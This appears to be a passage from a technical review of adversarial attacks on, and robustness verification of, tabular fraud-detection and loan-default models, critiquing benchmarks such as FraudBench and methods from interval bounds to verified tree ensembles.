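The positive cases in LCLD are defaults, not frauds. This version of the loan data has more loans and far more columns than the one the Luxembourg group used, so the results are not directly comparable. CCFD serves as a control. Its publishers replaced most of the original columns with anonymous mixtures of them, which leaves no rules for a record to violate, so discarding invalid records should not change the results on CCFD.

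FraudBench tests three models: a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from the network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. Including a tree-based model fills a gap, because *TabularBench* covers only neural networks.

The main white-box attack is CAPGD, limited to ten steps. It can change each column by up to 0.1, which for a numeric column means a tenth of its standard deviation. This is an L∞ limit, which applies to each column separately, so an attack on LCLD can change all 188 columns at once. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, found that attacks with L∞ limits succeed more often than those with L2 limits but make less subtle changes. Zeng and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds and report averages, so their counts have decimals.

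### The protocols

- Protocol A lets the attack change every column, and nobody checks whether the resulting record could exist.
- Protocol B takes the altered records from A and discards the invalid ones.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack, so that the search continues from a record that obeys the repaired rule. This is in-attack projection.
- Protocol C2 does the same and also freezes the columns that an attacker cannot control.

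The attack freezes columns with a mutability mask, a row of ones and zeros that multiplies each step of the attack. Values in columns marked zero stay the same. A borrower can state a different income or ask for a smaller loan, but cannot edit credit bureau records.

The main repair on LCLD concerns the monthly instalment, which follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

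instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to 9,000, which would use the whole budget if loan amounts had a standard deviation of 10,000. Under Protocol A, the attack changes the instalment separately and might leave it at 320, which a simple calculation would show to be wrong. Under C1, the software replaces it with the correct value, 298.93. This repair comes after the budget check, so the instalment can end up more than a tenth of a standard deviation from its original value.

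On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the repair applies to categories. The attack turns the ones and zeros that encode a category into fractions, such as a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the original category always keeps the largest value, so the repair restores it. Protocols C1 and C2 therefore test only changes to numeric columns on these datasets.

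### Valid flips and lost ranking quality

A flip is an altered record that the model classifies differently from the original. The table gives valid flips and PR-AUC for the undefended network.

| Dataset | Measure | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| LCLD | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
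| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| CCFD | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| CCFD | PR-AUC | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

The count of 3.7 valid flips on LCLD is low almost entirely because the test's search moves the loan amount and the instalment independently, so it hardly ever satisfies the equation that links them. The zeros on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov have a similar cause, since any movement in a category column produces an invalid fraction. A bank that used Protocol B would conclude that its loan model was safe, when the test had shown only that this attack rarely produces valid loan records.

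The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAPGD, though. Simonetto and colleagues designed the attack to penalise broken rules and recompute columns such as the instalment at every step. Zeng and colleagues describe the version in Protocols A and B as unmodified but also say that it enforces no constraints, which can both be true only if nobody gave it the rules. With the loan rules supplied, the original attack would behave more like C1. The gap between 3.7 and 2,071.0 therefore shows the effect of leaving out the rules and is little evidence against the published attack.

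The mask raises the number of valid flips on LCLD and lowers it on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the columns the attacker controls and those the model relies on. On LCLD, 73.2% of the flips under C1 were valid, which implies about 2,829 flips in total. C2 had 2,832, all valid, so the mask barely changed how often the attack fooled the network. C1 repairs only the instalment, so the attack can still break other rules, for instance by raising open accounts above total accounts. The mask prevents this by freezing the columns behind those rules, and the columns a borrower controls are still enough to change the decision.

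On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips under C1 and 4.3 under C2. Here the mask removed nearly all the attack's power because it freezes columns that the payment company computes internally, and the network relies heavily on those columns. The result depends on which columns the researchers chose to freeze, and they call their mask conservative.

Without constraints, the attack cut the network's PR-AUC by 12.5% on CCFD, 65.9% on LCLD, 82.6% on IEEE-CIS and 99.1% on Sparkov. Under C2, the drop shrank to about 5% on IEEE-CIS and 20% on Sparkov but stayed the same on LCLD, where PR-AUC fell from an already weak 0.308 to 0.105. A random ordering of the loans would score 0.20. With a fifth of the loans bad, 0.105 is close to the lowest possible score, so the attack almost reversed the ranking.

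PR-AUC and valid flips can give different pictures of an attack's effect. On Sparkov, C1 produced only 17 flips but cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.440, because scores can change order without crossing the threshold. On IEEE-CIS, C1 lowered PR-AUC almost as much as the free attack did, but more than half of the altered records were still invalid. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting both measures and the share of valid records, and these two cases support that recommendation.

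Protocol B's PR-AUC is harder to trust. On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was valid, so discarding the invalid ones should have left nothing to score. Yet the reported PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as without an attack, and the same happens on Sparkov. The most likely explanation is that the software put the original record back wherever the altered one was invalid. If so, Protocol B mostly measures how the model performs without an attack.

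### Networks and trees under black-box attack

CAPGD cannot run on XGBoost, so Zeng and colleagues use Square Attack to compare the three models. Square Attack tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that push the model's score in the wrong direction. The figures are PR-AUC.

| Dataset | Network, A | XGBoost, A | Ensemble, A | Network, B | XGBoost, B | Ensemble, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
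| CCFD | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the network ranks first under Protocol A and last under Protocol B, while XGBoost does the reverse. On LCLD, the top model changes from XGBoost to the ensemble. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can determine which model a bank would choose.

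The reversal is real but less interesting than it looks. Wherever there are rules to check, the network's scores under Protocol B are all within 0.003 of its scores without an attack. The comparison is therefore largely between models under attack and models not under attack, and XGBoost unsurprisingly wins when there is no attack. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only under Protocols A and B, so we still don't know whether trees or networks cope better with attacks that stay valid throughout, which is what a bank would want to know.

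On the LCLD loan data, Square Attack changed 2,797.3 of the network's decisions but only 290.3 of XGBoost's, so trees look more robust by this count. Many small changes leave a tree's stepwise score unchanged. This can protect the tree, but it also gives a random search no feedback to guide it, so the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. The same doubt applied to the random forest in the Luxembourg experiments, which looked fairly robust until it was tested on records altered to fool a neural network.

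HopSkipJump, the third attack, uses only the model's decisions, not its scores. It starts from a record that the model gets wrong and moves back towards the original, staying near the boundary where the decision changes. Because it is slow, Zeng and colleagues ran it only on XGBoost, and not with every seed. On IEEE-CIS and LCLD, the results were close to those of Square Attack. But on CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, about what random guessing would achieve. Zeng and colleagues state no budget for HopSkipJump, so it may have changed the records much more than Square Attack did. Still, a tester who ran only Square Attack would have seen no problem with this model.

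### Three defences

The defence results use Protocol C2, except on CCFD, where only Protocol A applies. The figures are again PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | Network, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

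Adversarial training was the best defence on all three datasets with rules. On LCLD and IEEE-CIS, the defended network scored higher under attack than the undefended one without attack, so part of the gain may come from better training in general rather than from resistance to attack.

Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. It is unlikely to stop this attack, because shifting a column by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes a value past the limit. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made the results worse. Unusually large payments are informative about fraud, and clipping makes them look more alike, which may explain the worse results.

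On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scored 0.030 under C2, which freezes most of the useful columns, but 0.063 under an unrestricted Square Attack. This is odd, because tighter limits should make an attack weaker. Zeng and colleagues also do not explain how they ran a gradient attack on an ensemble that contains XGBoost. Until someone does, neither these scores nor the good result on CCFD is a sound basis for deciding whether to use ensembles.

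### Small samples and ambiguous flips

PR-AUC is also unreliable on CCFD because the test set contains so few frauds. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues drew 10% of each dataset and used a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about 5,700 CCFD payments, about ten of them fraudulent. Moving one fraud up or down the ranking can change PR-AUC considerably. Without an attack, the undefended network's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.189, and the drop from 0.683 to 0.598 is well within that variation. LCLD does not have this problem because its test set contains more than 5,000 bad loans.

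Ten steps of a single gradient attack is also a weak test. A more thorough search might find many more than the 4.3 valid flips this attack found on IEEE-CIS, as MOEVA often did in the Luxembourg experiments. Zeng and colleagues list comparisons with MOEVA and CAA as future work.

FraudBench's headline result is ambiguous because the flip count includes any change of decision, even when a good borrower's altered application is classified as a default, which no borrower would want. In the Luxembourg experiments, by contrast, every success on the loan data is a bad loan that gets through. The Sparkov results suggest that FraudBench's count does include unwanted flips. Square Attack flipped 163 of the network's decisions on average, but the test set should contain only about 156 frauds, and the network would have missed some of those without any attack. On LCLD, good loans outnumber bad ones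 four to one, so some of the 2,832.3 flips, possibly most, could be good loans flagged as bad.

The count is still useful because false alerts take up analysts' time, and errors in a customer's data could cause such alerts without any attacker. But it measures how unstable the network's decisions are, not how many defaulters would get a loan. A bank needs those two numbers separately.

### What an attack costs and earns

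A budget of 0.1 per column treats a new email address and a new credit history as equally hard to obtain, if it allows either. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest money as a better limit. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* had already developed such a test, on the same IEEE-CIS payments. It gives every change a price and assumes that an attacker acts only if

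gain − cost ≥ τ

where the gain is the amount of the payment and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. The researchers put the cost at $0.10 for a different device type, $0.20 for a different email domain and $20 for a different type of card.

Suppose the model flags a fraudulent payment of $300, and only changing both the email domain and the card type would reverse its decision. These changes cost $20.20, so the attacker goes ahead and makes $279.80. On a payment of $15, the attacker would lose $5.20 by making the same changes, and so gives up. A test with a fixed budget of $10 would count both payments as safe, even though the attacker would profit from the first.

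The search needs only the model's scores. At each step, it picks the change that moves the score the most per dollar. Averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet, it succeeded on 45.3% of correctly classified cases with a $10 budget and 56.6% with a $30 budget. Against TabNet, it succeeded almost every time, with an average profit of $125.

These results are very different from the 4.3 valid flips under Protocol C2. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the FraudBench budget does not allow changes to categorical features, which include device, email domain and card type. The test presented as closest to deployment therefore leaves out the easiest changes a fraudster could make.

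A cost-based test also gives a bank a minimum standard for defences. The simplest defence is to blank out the three columns that the attacker can alter. On a version of the data with equal numbers of frauds and harmless payments, this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% and made the modelled attacks impossible. Any more complex defence has to keep accuracy above 68.5%. Adversarial training against an attacker with $30 to spend reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the columns was preferable.

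Training worked better with a separate budget for each payment, equal to the payment's value minus the attacker's required profit. This concentrates protection on the payments most worth attacking, and it also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. Training against a fixed budget did not offer the same protection against profit-seeking attackers. On a set of home loans, a profit-seeking attacker earned more against one model trained that way than against an undefended model.

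Kireev and colleagues later extended the approach to trees. They gave the attacker $10 and only allowed attempts to make fraud pass as harmless. The accuracy of LightGBM on IEEE-CIS fell from 81.2% to 53.9%. Half of the rows are fraudulent and the attack leaves the other half alone, so a loss of 27.3 points in accuracy means that recall on fraud fell by about 55 points. A new type of card costs more than $10, so the attacker changed only the email domain and the device type.

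The defence first trains a neural network under attack to learn a numerical description of each category, called an embedding. It then merges categories whose embeddings are nearly identical and trains the trees on the merged categories. If a fraudster can swap one email domain for another almost for free, the trees may then treat both domains as the same. With this defence, LightGBM's accuracy was 79.3% without an attack and 78.5% with one. On a set of fraudulent bank account applications, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 49.2% to 67.5% but lowered accuracy without an attack by six points.

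All of this depends on the prices. The defender does not need to know them exactly, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. But prices change, and underestimating the attacker's budget leaves the model exposed. The 2022 experiments also avoid columns that depend on one another, so they have no equivalent of the instalment rule. A realistic test for a lender would need both the prices and FraudBench's repairs, which neither group has combined.

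### A single score and its threshold

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that takes a third approach to unrealistic records. It keeps them but gives them less weight, then combines the results of several attacks into one score from 0 to 100. The researchers demonstrate it on a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical columns, so the results are not direct evidence about fraud detection. A bank could apply AURORA to its own tables, but it would then be relying on the tool's definition of a plausible record.

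An altered record keeps its full weight if its distance from the original is no more than

threshold = 2 × (number of categorical columns) + sum of the absolute medians of the numeric columns

Changing one category counts as a distance of 2 because one column goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The weight falls steadily beyond the threshold, reaching a tenth at twice the threshold.

In the demonstration, the threshold was 4.03, of which the two categorical columns supplied 4 and the numeric columns 0.03. An attack can therefore replace both categories, a distance of 4, and still count as fully plausible. HopSkipJump, with a correction that makes its categories valid, had a typical distance of exactly 4.0 and lost no weight. The same would happen on any table, because each categorical column raises the threshold by exactly the distance that changing it adds. A card payment with a new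 merchant type, card brand, email domain and device would still count as fully plausible. An attack that leaves the categories unchanged can instead use the whole threshold distance on numeric columns. The medians don't help much either, because a median shows the middle of a column, not how much the column varies.

The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often attacks force a chosen wrong answer, how often they change the prediction at all, and how much they reduce accuracy. The first two use the adjusted weights. CatBoost scored 65, which the tool labels "robust". But one of the four attacks in that average never changed a prediction, and including ineffective attacks raises the score. Without that attack, CatBoost would score about 53 and be labeled "moderately robust".

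The tool also reports a worst-case score, based on the strongest attack for each percentage, and the same model scored only 13 on this measure. That score comes from an attack designed for tables, which changed 89.2% of the predictions without exceeding the threshold. When Silva and colleagues tested the same model with only the original attacks, which ignore the rules of tabular data, its worst-case score rose to 73 and its average to 83, or "very robust". The scores rose because nearly all the altered records were impossible, so the tool gave them almost no weight, just as Protocol B discards them. Silva and colleagues present the 83 as a warning that a user could misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong attacks.

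## Proving that a small change cannot alter a prediction

An attack test can reveal a weakness in a model but cannot prove that none exists, because the search may miss a damaging record, as it did with the random forest in the Luxembourg experiments. Verification uses the model's arithmetic to try to prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction. If the proof succeeds, the prediction is certified.

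Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that a model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness, and the share of cases a verifier can certify is a lower bound. Suppose attacks fail on 70% of a bank's fraud cases and a verifier certifies 40%. The model is then robust on 40% to 70% of them. Mu and Lim note that this gap often stays wide in practice.

### Proofs for one small network

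An example network has two input columns, a and b, and two hidden units. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

- h₁ = ReLU(2a + b − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(a − b)
- score = h₁ − h₂

The model flags a record if its score is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.6 and the model flags the record. Each column can then change by up to ε.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. For ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest value of 2a + b − 1 is 0.4, and the highest of a − b is 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which proves that no change within ε can remove the flag. The proof takes little more computation than two ordinary predictions.

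For ε = 0.15, the same steps give a lowest score of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, so the proof fails. But no record in the range scores that low, because the calculation combines the smallest h₁, which needs a = 0.45, with the largest h₂, which needs a = 0.75. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how a loose bound can cross the decision boundary, so that the tool labels a robust record non-robust. The paper is about image-style classifiers, but the same error occurs on tabular data, so a failed interval proof leaves the record's robustness unknown.

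Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve how each unit depends on a and b. When a − b is between −0.2 and 0.4, h₂ is at most ⅔(a − b + 0.2), a straight line that lies on or above the ReLU over that range. Substituting this line for h₂ in the score gives a lower limit of 0.05, which is enough to certify the flag.

An exact method finds the true minimum by treating each side of the bend as a separate case:

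- If a ≥ b, then h₂ = a − b and the score is a + 2b − 1, which is at least 0.15.
- If a < b, then h₂ = 0 and the score is 2a + b − 1, which is more than 0.35.

A mixed-integer solver represents the second unit's two cases with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. The rules h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ a − b, h₂ ≤ 0.4d and h₂ ≤ a − b + 0.2(1 − d) force h₂ to equal a − b when d is 1 and zero when d is 0. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches a logical version of the problem for a record in the range with a score of zero or less. If it rules out every case, the flag is certified. The first unit doesn't need to be split into cases because 2a + b − 1 stays positive throughout the range. In a larger network, 30 units of uncertain sign could produce more than a billion combinations of cases.

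| ε | Lowest score by intervals | By linear bounds | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.125 |

For ε = 0.25, the flag can disappear. The record (0.35, 0.25) scores −0.1, so no sound method could certify the flag. The minimum score is slightly lower and occurs at (0.375, 0.25). That point is not a corner of the range, so checking only the extreme values of each column can miss the minimum. The flag holds for every ε below 0.2, but intervals can certify it only for ε below 0.12.

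A Lipschitz bound gives a similar guarantee. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, so no change smaller than s/L can remove a flag with score s. In the example, h₁ can change by 3ε and h₂ by 2ε. Adding these separate bounds shows that L is at most 5, so no change below 0.6/5 = 0.12 can remove the flag. The true constant is 3, because the two units partly cancel, and it gives the exact limit of 0.2. Once L is known, checking each record takes one division. A tight L is hard to find for a deep network, because errors multiply from layer to layer. Boosted trees have no finite L, because their scores jump.

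Randomised smoothing replaces the model with a vote. It adds random noise to the record many times, gets the model's decision on each noisy copy, and returns the majority decision. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies keeps the flag, the majority cannot change for any alteration whose L2 length is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, about 99.6% of noisy copies of the example record keep the flag. A tester can only sample them, so suppose the sample supports a share of at least 99%. The certified distance is then 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23.

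Smoothing works on any model that returns decisions, including trees and foundation models. However, it needs thousands of predictions per record, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong because the random sample was misleading. The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of a record, not to the original model, so a bank would have to use the vote in production. Normally distributed noise also produces impossible values, such as changing four payments to 3.8.

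### What exactness costs

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, need time that grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. Most current tools try to combine the strengths of both through branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The tool first tries a fast approximate proof. If that fails and the suspected counterexample is not real, the tool picks one ReLU, splits the problem into its two cases and tries again on each.

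An annual competition ranks these tools on the same problems, using machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first. It optimises linear bounds on a graphics processor, adds branch and bound, and switches to mixed-integer solving for smaller networks. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing.

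In practice, an exact method can prove less than an approximate one. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, using 20 problems for one safety property. A commercial tool's interval bounds took 0.06 seconds per problem and proved none. An approximate method that tracks dependencies took 0.69 seconds per problem and proved ten. The exact version proved only eight, because nine problems reached the 15-minute limit.

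Tumlin and colleagues also report one of the few recent results on tabular data about people, using the Adult Census dataset. They certified that a network's prediction for a person stays the same when a sensitive attribute changes and every other column moves by up to ε. Their small network has two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, and their medium network has a single hidden layer of 50 units.

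| ε for the other columns | Small: certified | Small: seconds per row | Medium: certified | Medium: seconds per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

Both networks are tiny, yet certification time still rises steeply with the budget. At 98.7 seconds each, certifying a million payments would take more than three years on the same 24-core machine. A bank could certify a sample of past cases before deploying a model, but it could not run this method on each payment before authorising it.

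### Training a model to obey a rule everywhere

Certificates for single records are also weak protection against fraud because they cover only the records someone tested, and fraudsters choose new ones. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore trained classifiers with properties that hold for every possible input. These properties still hold when the data drift, although the model's accuracy can fall.

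The researchers used three tabular tasks: detecting websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency (4,000 sites, 7 features), spam accounts on Twitter (40,000 accounts, 15 features) and spam links on Twitter (422,672 links, 25 features). The spam-account task is the closest to bank fraud, because the researchers asked what each way of evading detection would cost. They examined 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names. Changing an account's description or the number of links in its tweets costs almost nothing.

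Five properties came out of this analysis:

- Monotonicity: raising a suspicious feature, such as the number of accounts followed, never lowers the score.
- Stability: changing a cheap feature to any value at all moves the score by no more than a constant c.
- High confidence: if the model is at least 98% sure that an account is spam, changing one cheap feature cannot clear it.
- Redundancy: to clear such an account, an attacker has to change features from at least two groups of cheap features.
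- Small neighbourhood: if every feature moves by at most a set fraction of its standard deviation, the score moves by no more than a set amount.

The models are not neural networks. Chen and colleagues call them logic ensembles, which are sums of if-then rules and include boosted trees as a special case. Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations:

1. Add a small tree to the model with ordinary boosting.
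2. Ask an integer-programming solver for two inputs that violate a property.
3. Turn that pair into a constraint on the model's weights and retrain under all constraints so far.
4. Return to step 2 until the solver proves that no violating pair exists, then add the next tree.

In their example, the solver finds that a site with three background processes scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The new constraint requires the first score to be at least as high as the second. The procedure can fail if the constraints contradict one another, but it succeeded for all 15 models they trained.

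On the spam accounts, the cost in accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Property | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 87.0 | 2.3 |
| XGBoost | Monotonicity | 86.7 | 2.7 |
| Network with non-negative weights | Monotonicity | 78.3 | 2.5 |
| Unconstrained monotonic network | Monotonicity | 86.0 | 3.9 |
| Logic ensemble | Monotonicity | 83.2 | 3.2 |
| Logic ensemble | Stability | 86.0 | 2.1 |
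| Logic ensemble | All five | 81.6 | 2.4 |

A bank that only wants monotonicity can use XGBoost's built-in option, which did better than the new method. Two kinds of neural network also guarantee monotonicity by construction. The first keeps every weight non-negative, so raising an input can never lower the score, but the network loses much of its flexibility. The second, the "unconstrained" design, keeps the function's derivative non-negative instead and recovers most of the lost recall.

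Chen and colleagues describe the overall loss in performance as modest, which is fair for the spam accounts but less so for the mining websites, where the model with four properties still caught everything but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. At those rates, a million payments, 999,000 of them harmless, would produce about 32,000 false alerts instead of 3,000. Training took a median of 25 minutes on the smallest dataset and three days on the largest, compared with one minute for XGBoost.

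Some of the proved properties are also weaker than they sound. On both Twitter tasks, the stability constant is 8, which allows an account's score to fall by 8. With the usual logistic conversion from scores to probabilities, that can take the account from 98% likely to be spam to 2%. The high-confidence property is more useful, but it rules out only attacks that change one feature at a time, and only features that are cheap to change.

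Even so, the high-confidence model did better on the spam links than the simplest defence, which is to drop the features an attacker can change cheaply. It had a recall of 97.6% and a ROC AUC of 0.986, compared with 79.9% and 0.961 for a tree model of the same size without those features. Blanking out columns was also the minimum standard in the cost-based attacks on card payments. Banks therefore have some reason to expect that a proved limit on the effect of such features would keep more accuracy than blanking them out, although none of these studies tried it on payments.

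For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on attacked examples of the same properties. Attacks still found violations in most of them, including all of those for spam links. Where the attack found no violation, the researchers recorded the result as unknown.

Proofs over all inputs remain harder for networks. The usual definition of global robustness requires any two records within ε of each other to have scores within some δ, so a proof has to compare two runs of the network. Fukuda and colleagues split cases on the difference between the two runs, and solved more of their 817 problems, which involve aircraft and images, than methods that split on single units. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) includes a tabular dataset with 561 features from wearable sensors, and notes that no standard set of test problems exists for global robustness.

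A global guarantee can also be empty. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) used networks made of logic gates on the Adult data and searched for the confidence above which no prediction could change. The solver held the categorical columns fixed and let the value in each numeric column cross a few of its cut points. When it allowed four or five crossings, the threshold was higher than any confidence the networks could reach, so the guarantee applied to no predictions.

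### Verifying boosted trees

Trees are easier to reason about because they divide the inputs into a finite number of regions with one score each. A fast lower bound adds up the lowest leaf each tree can reach. Like interval bounds, it can be too low because it minimises each part separately, even when no single input gives all those minimums. Suppose an amount may lie anywhere from €240 to €270. One tree gives −0.3 below €250 and +0.5 above, and another gives +0.4 below €260 and −0.3 above. The lowest leaves add up to −0.6, but no amount is both below €250 and above €260. The true minimum is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, which occurs below €250.

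Exact solvers can rule out such combinations for fairly large models. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for "glitches", where a small steady increase in one column makes the prediction change and then change back. A fraud model with a glitch might flag payments of €300 and €310 but not €305. The search finished in about an hour and a half for most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined, and three oncologists confirmed that one in a breast-cancer model was an error.

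The problem is still NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grows exponentially with the depth and the number of trees. It also found boosted trees far easier to verify than random forests, so a bank choosing between them has a practical reason to prefer boosting.

Finding one violation reveals little about how common violations are. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore count the input regions in which changing chosen columns can shift the score by more than a set margin. Their tool estimates this count within a stated error and confidence, and they tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. An empty region adds as much to the count as one containing half the bank's customers, so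 a bank would still need to weight the regions by its own data.

### What a certificate leaves out

Whether a prediction can be certified depends on which changes the proof must cover. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) argue in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that an equal ε on every input suits images better than other data, and they recommend separate lower and upper limits for each column. Separate limits help with the €312 card payment from the first section. If only the amount can change, by up to €12.60, interval bounds give a score of at least 0.22 and certify the alert at the threshold of 0.20. If the number of recent payments can also be three instead of four, no method can certify the alert, because that change alone removes the alert. Both results are correct, so the bank needs someone who knows how payments vary to decide which changes the proof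 should cover.

Categorical columns encoded as ones and zeros need separate treatment, because a proof that allows only small changes to these values covers impossible records but no real change of category. In the network-traffic tests by Silva and colleagues, an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. To avoid impossible categories, a verifier can fix each permitted category in turn and prove that small changes to the numeric columns do not alter the prediction. One column with twelve merchant types requires twelve proofs, and three columns with twelve categories each require 1,728, because each combination needs its own proof.

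Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, so rules relating columns, such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", had no standard form. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can express these, as well as nonlinear operations and properties that compare two runs of a network. A lender could in principle use it to limit a proof to valid loan records, just as the better attacks already limit themselves to valid records.

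Some instability is unavoidable when a decision depends on a cut-off. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university with a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost equal grades must get different decisions if they fall on either side of it. Similarly, a small change can cause an honest customer just below a fraud threshold to be flagged. Of 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test records, they judged 35 to be expected, because nearby training records also had different labels. Another 137 were unexpected, and 86 had too little nearby data to judge.

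If a fraud and an honest payment lie within 2ε of each other, no training method can produce a model that classifies both correctly with certificates of size ε, because the point halfway between them is within ε of both and can't have two labels. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers create such pairs. Raising ε in training then forces the model to miss some frauds or flag some honest people. A model can instead abstain near the boundary, which gives a bank's analysts more cases to review.

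A certified prediction can still be wrong. Missing a fraud is worse when the "harmless" prediction is certified, because small corrections to the data will not reveal the mistake. The figure to ask for is certified recall, the share of all frauds that the model catches with a certified prediction. If a model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and 500 of those alerts have certificates, certified recall is 50%, regardless of how many harmless payments are certified.

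Finally, a proof about a network may not hold for the software that runs it, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs but still allow a discrepancy of 0.0001 in a network's output. Compressing a network to run faster causes larger differences. When Tumlin and colleagues allowed for rounding in one layer, of about the size that 8-bit storage causes, they could still certify 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. Retraining changes the weights, so a bank has to repeat the proof for each new version of its model.

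### Guarantees that allow exceptions

When a full proof takes too much computation, a tester can instead show that most changes leave the prediction the same. In the small network with ε = 0.25, the records that lose the flag fill a triangle covering 2.25% of the permitted range. If errors are spread evenly over the range, 97.75% of them leave the flag in place. This may be good enough for mistyped numbers, but an attacker who can find the triangle will choose a change inside it every time.

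Random sampling can estimate how often small changes alter a prediction, without access to the model's weights. If none of 3,000 random changes alters the decision, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such changes would. Mu and Lim object that guarantees of this kind are often hard to interpret because they combine two tolerances, typically by limiting the probability that the share of harmful changes exceeds a set threshold. They propose a single measure with an exact statistical test. Like most work in this area, their method targets large image models.

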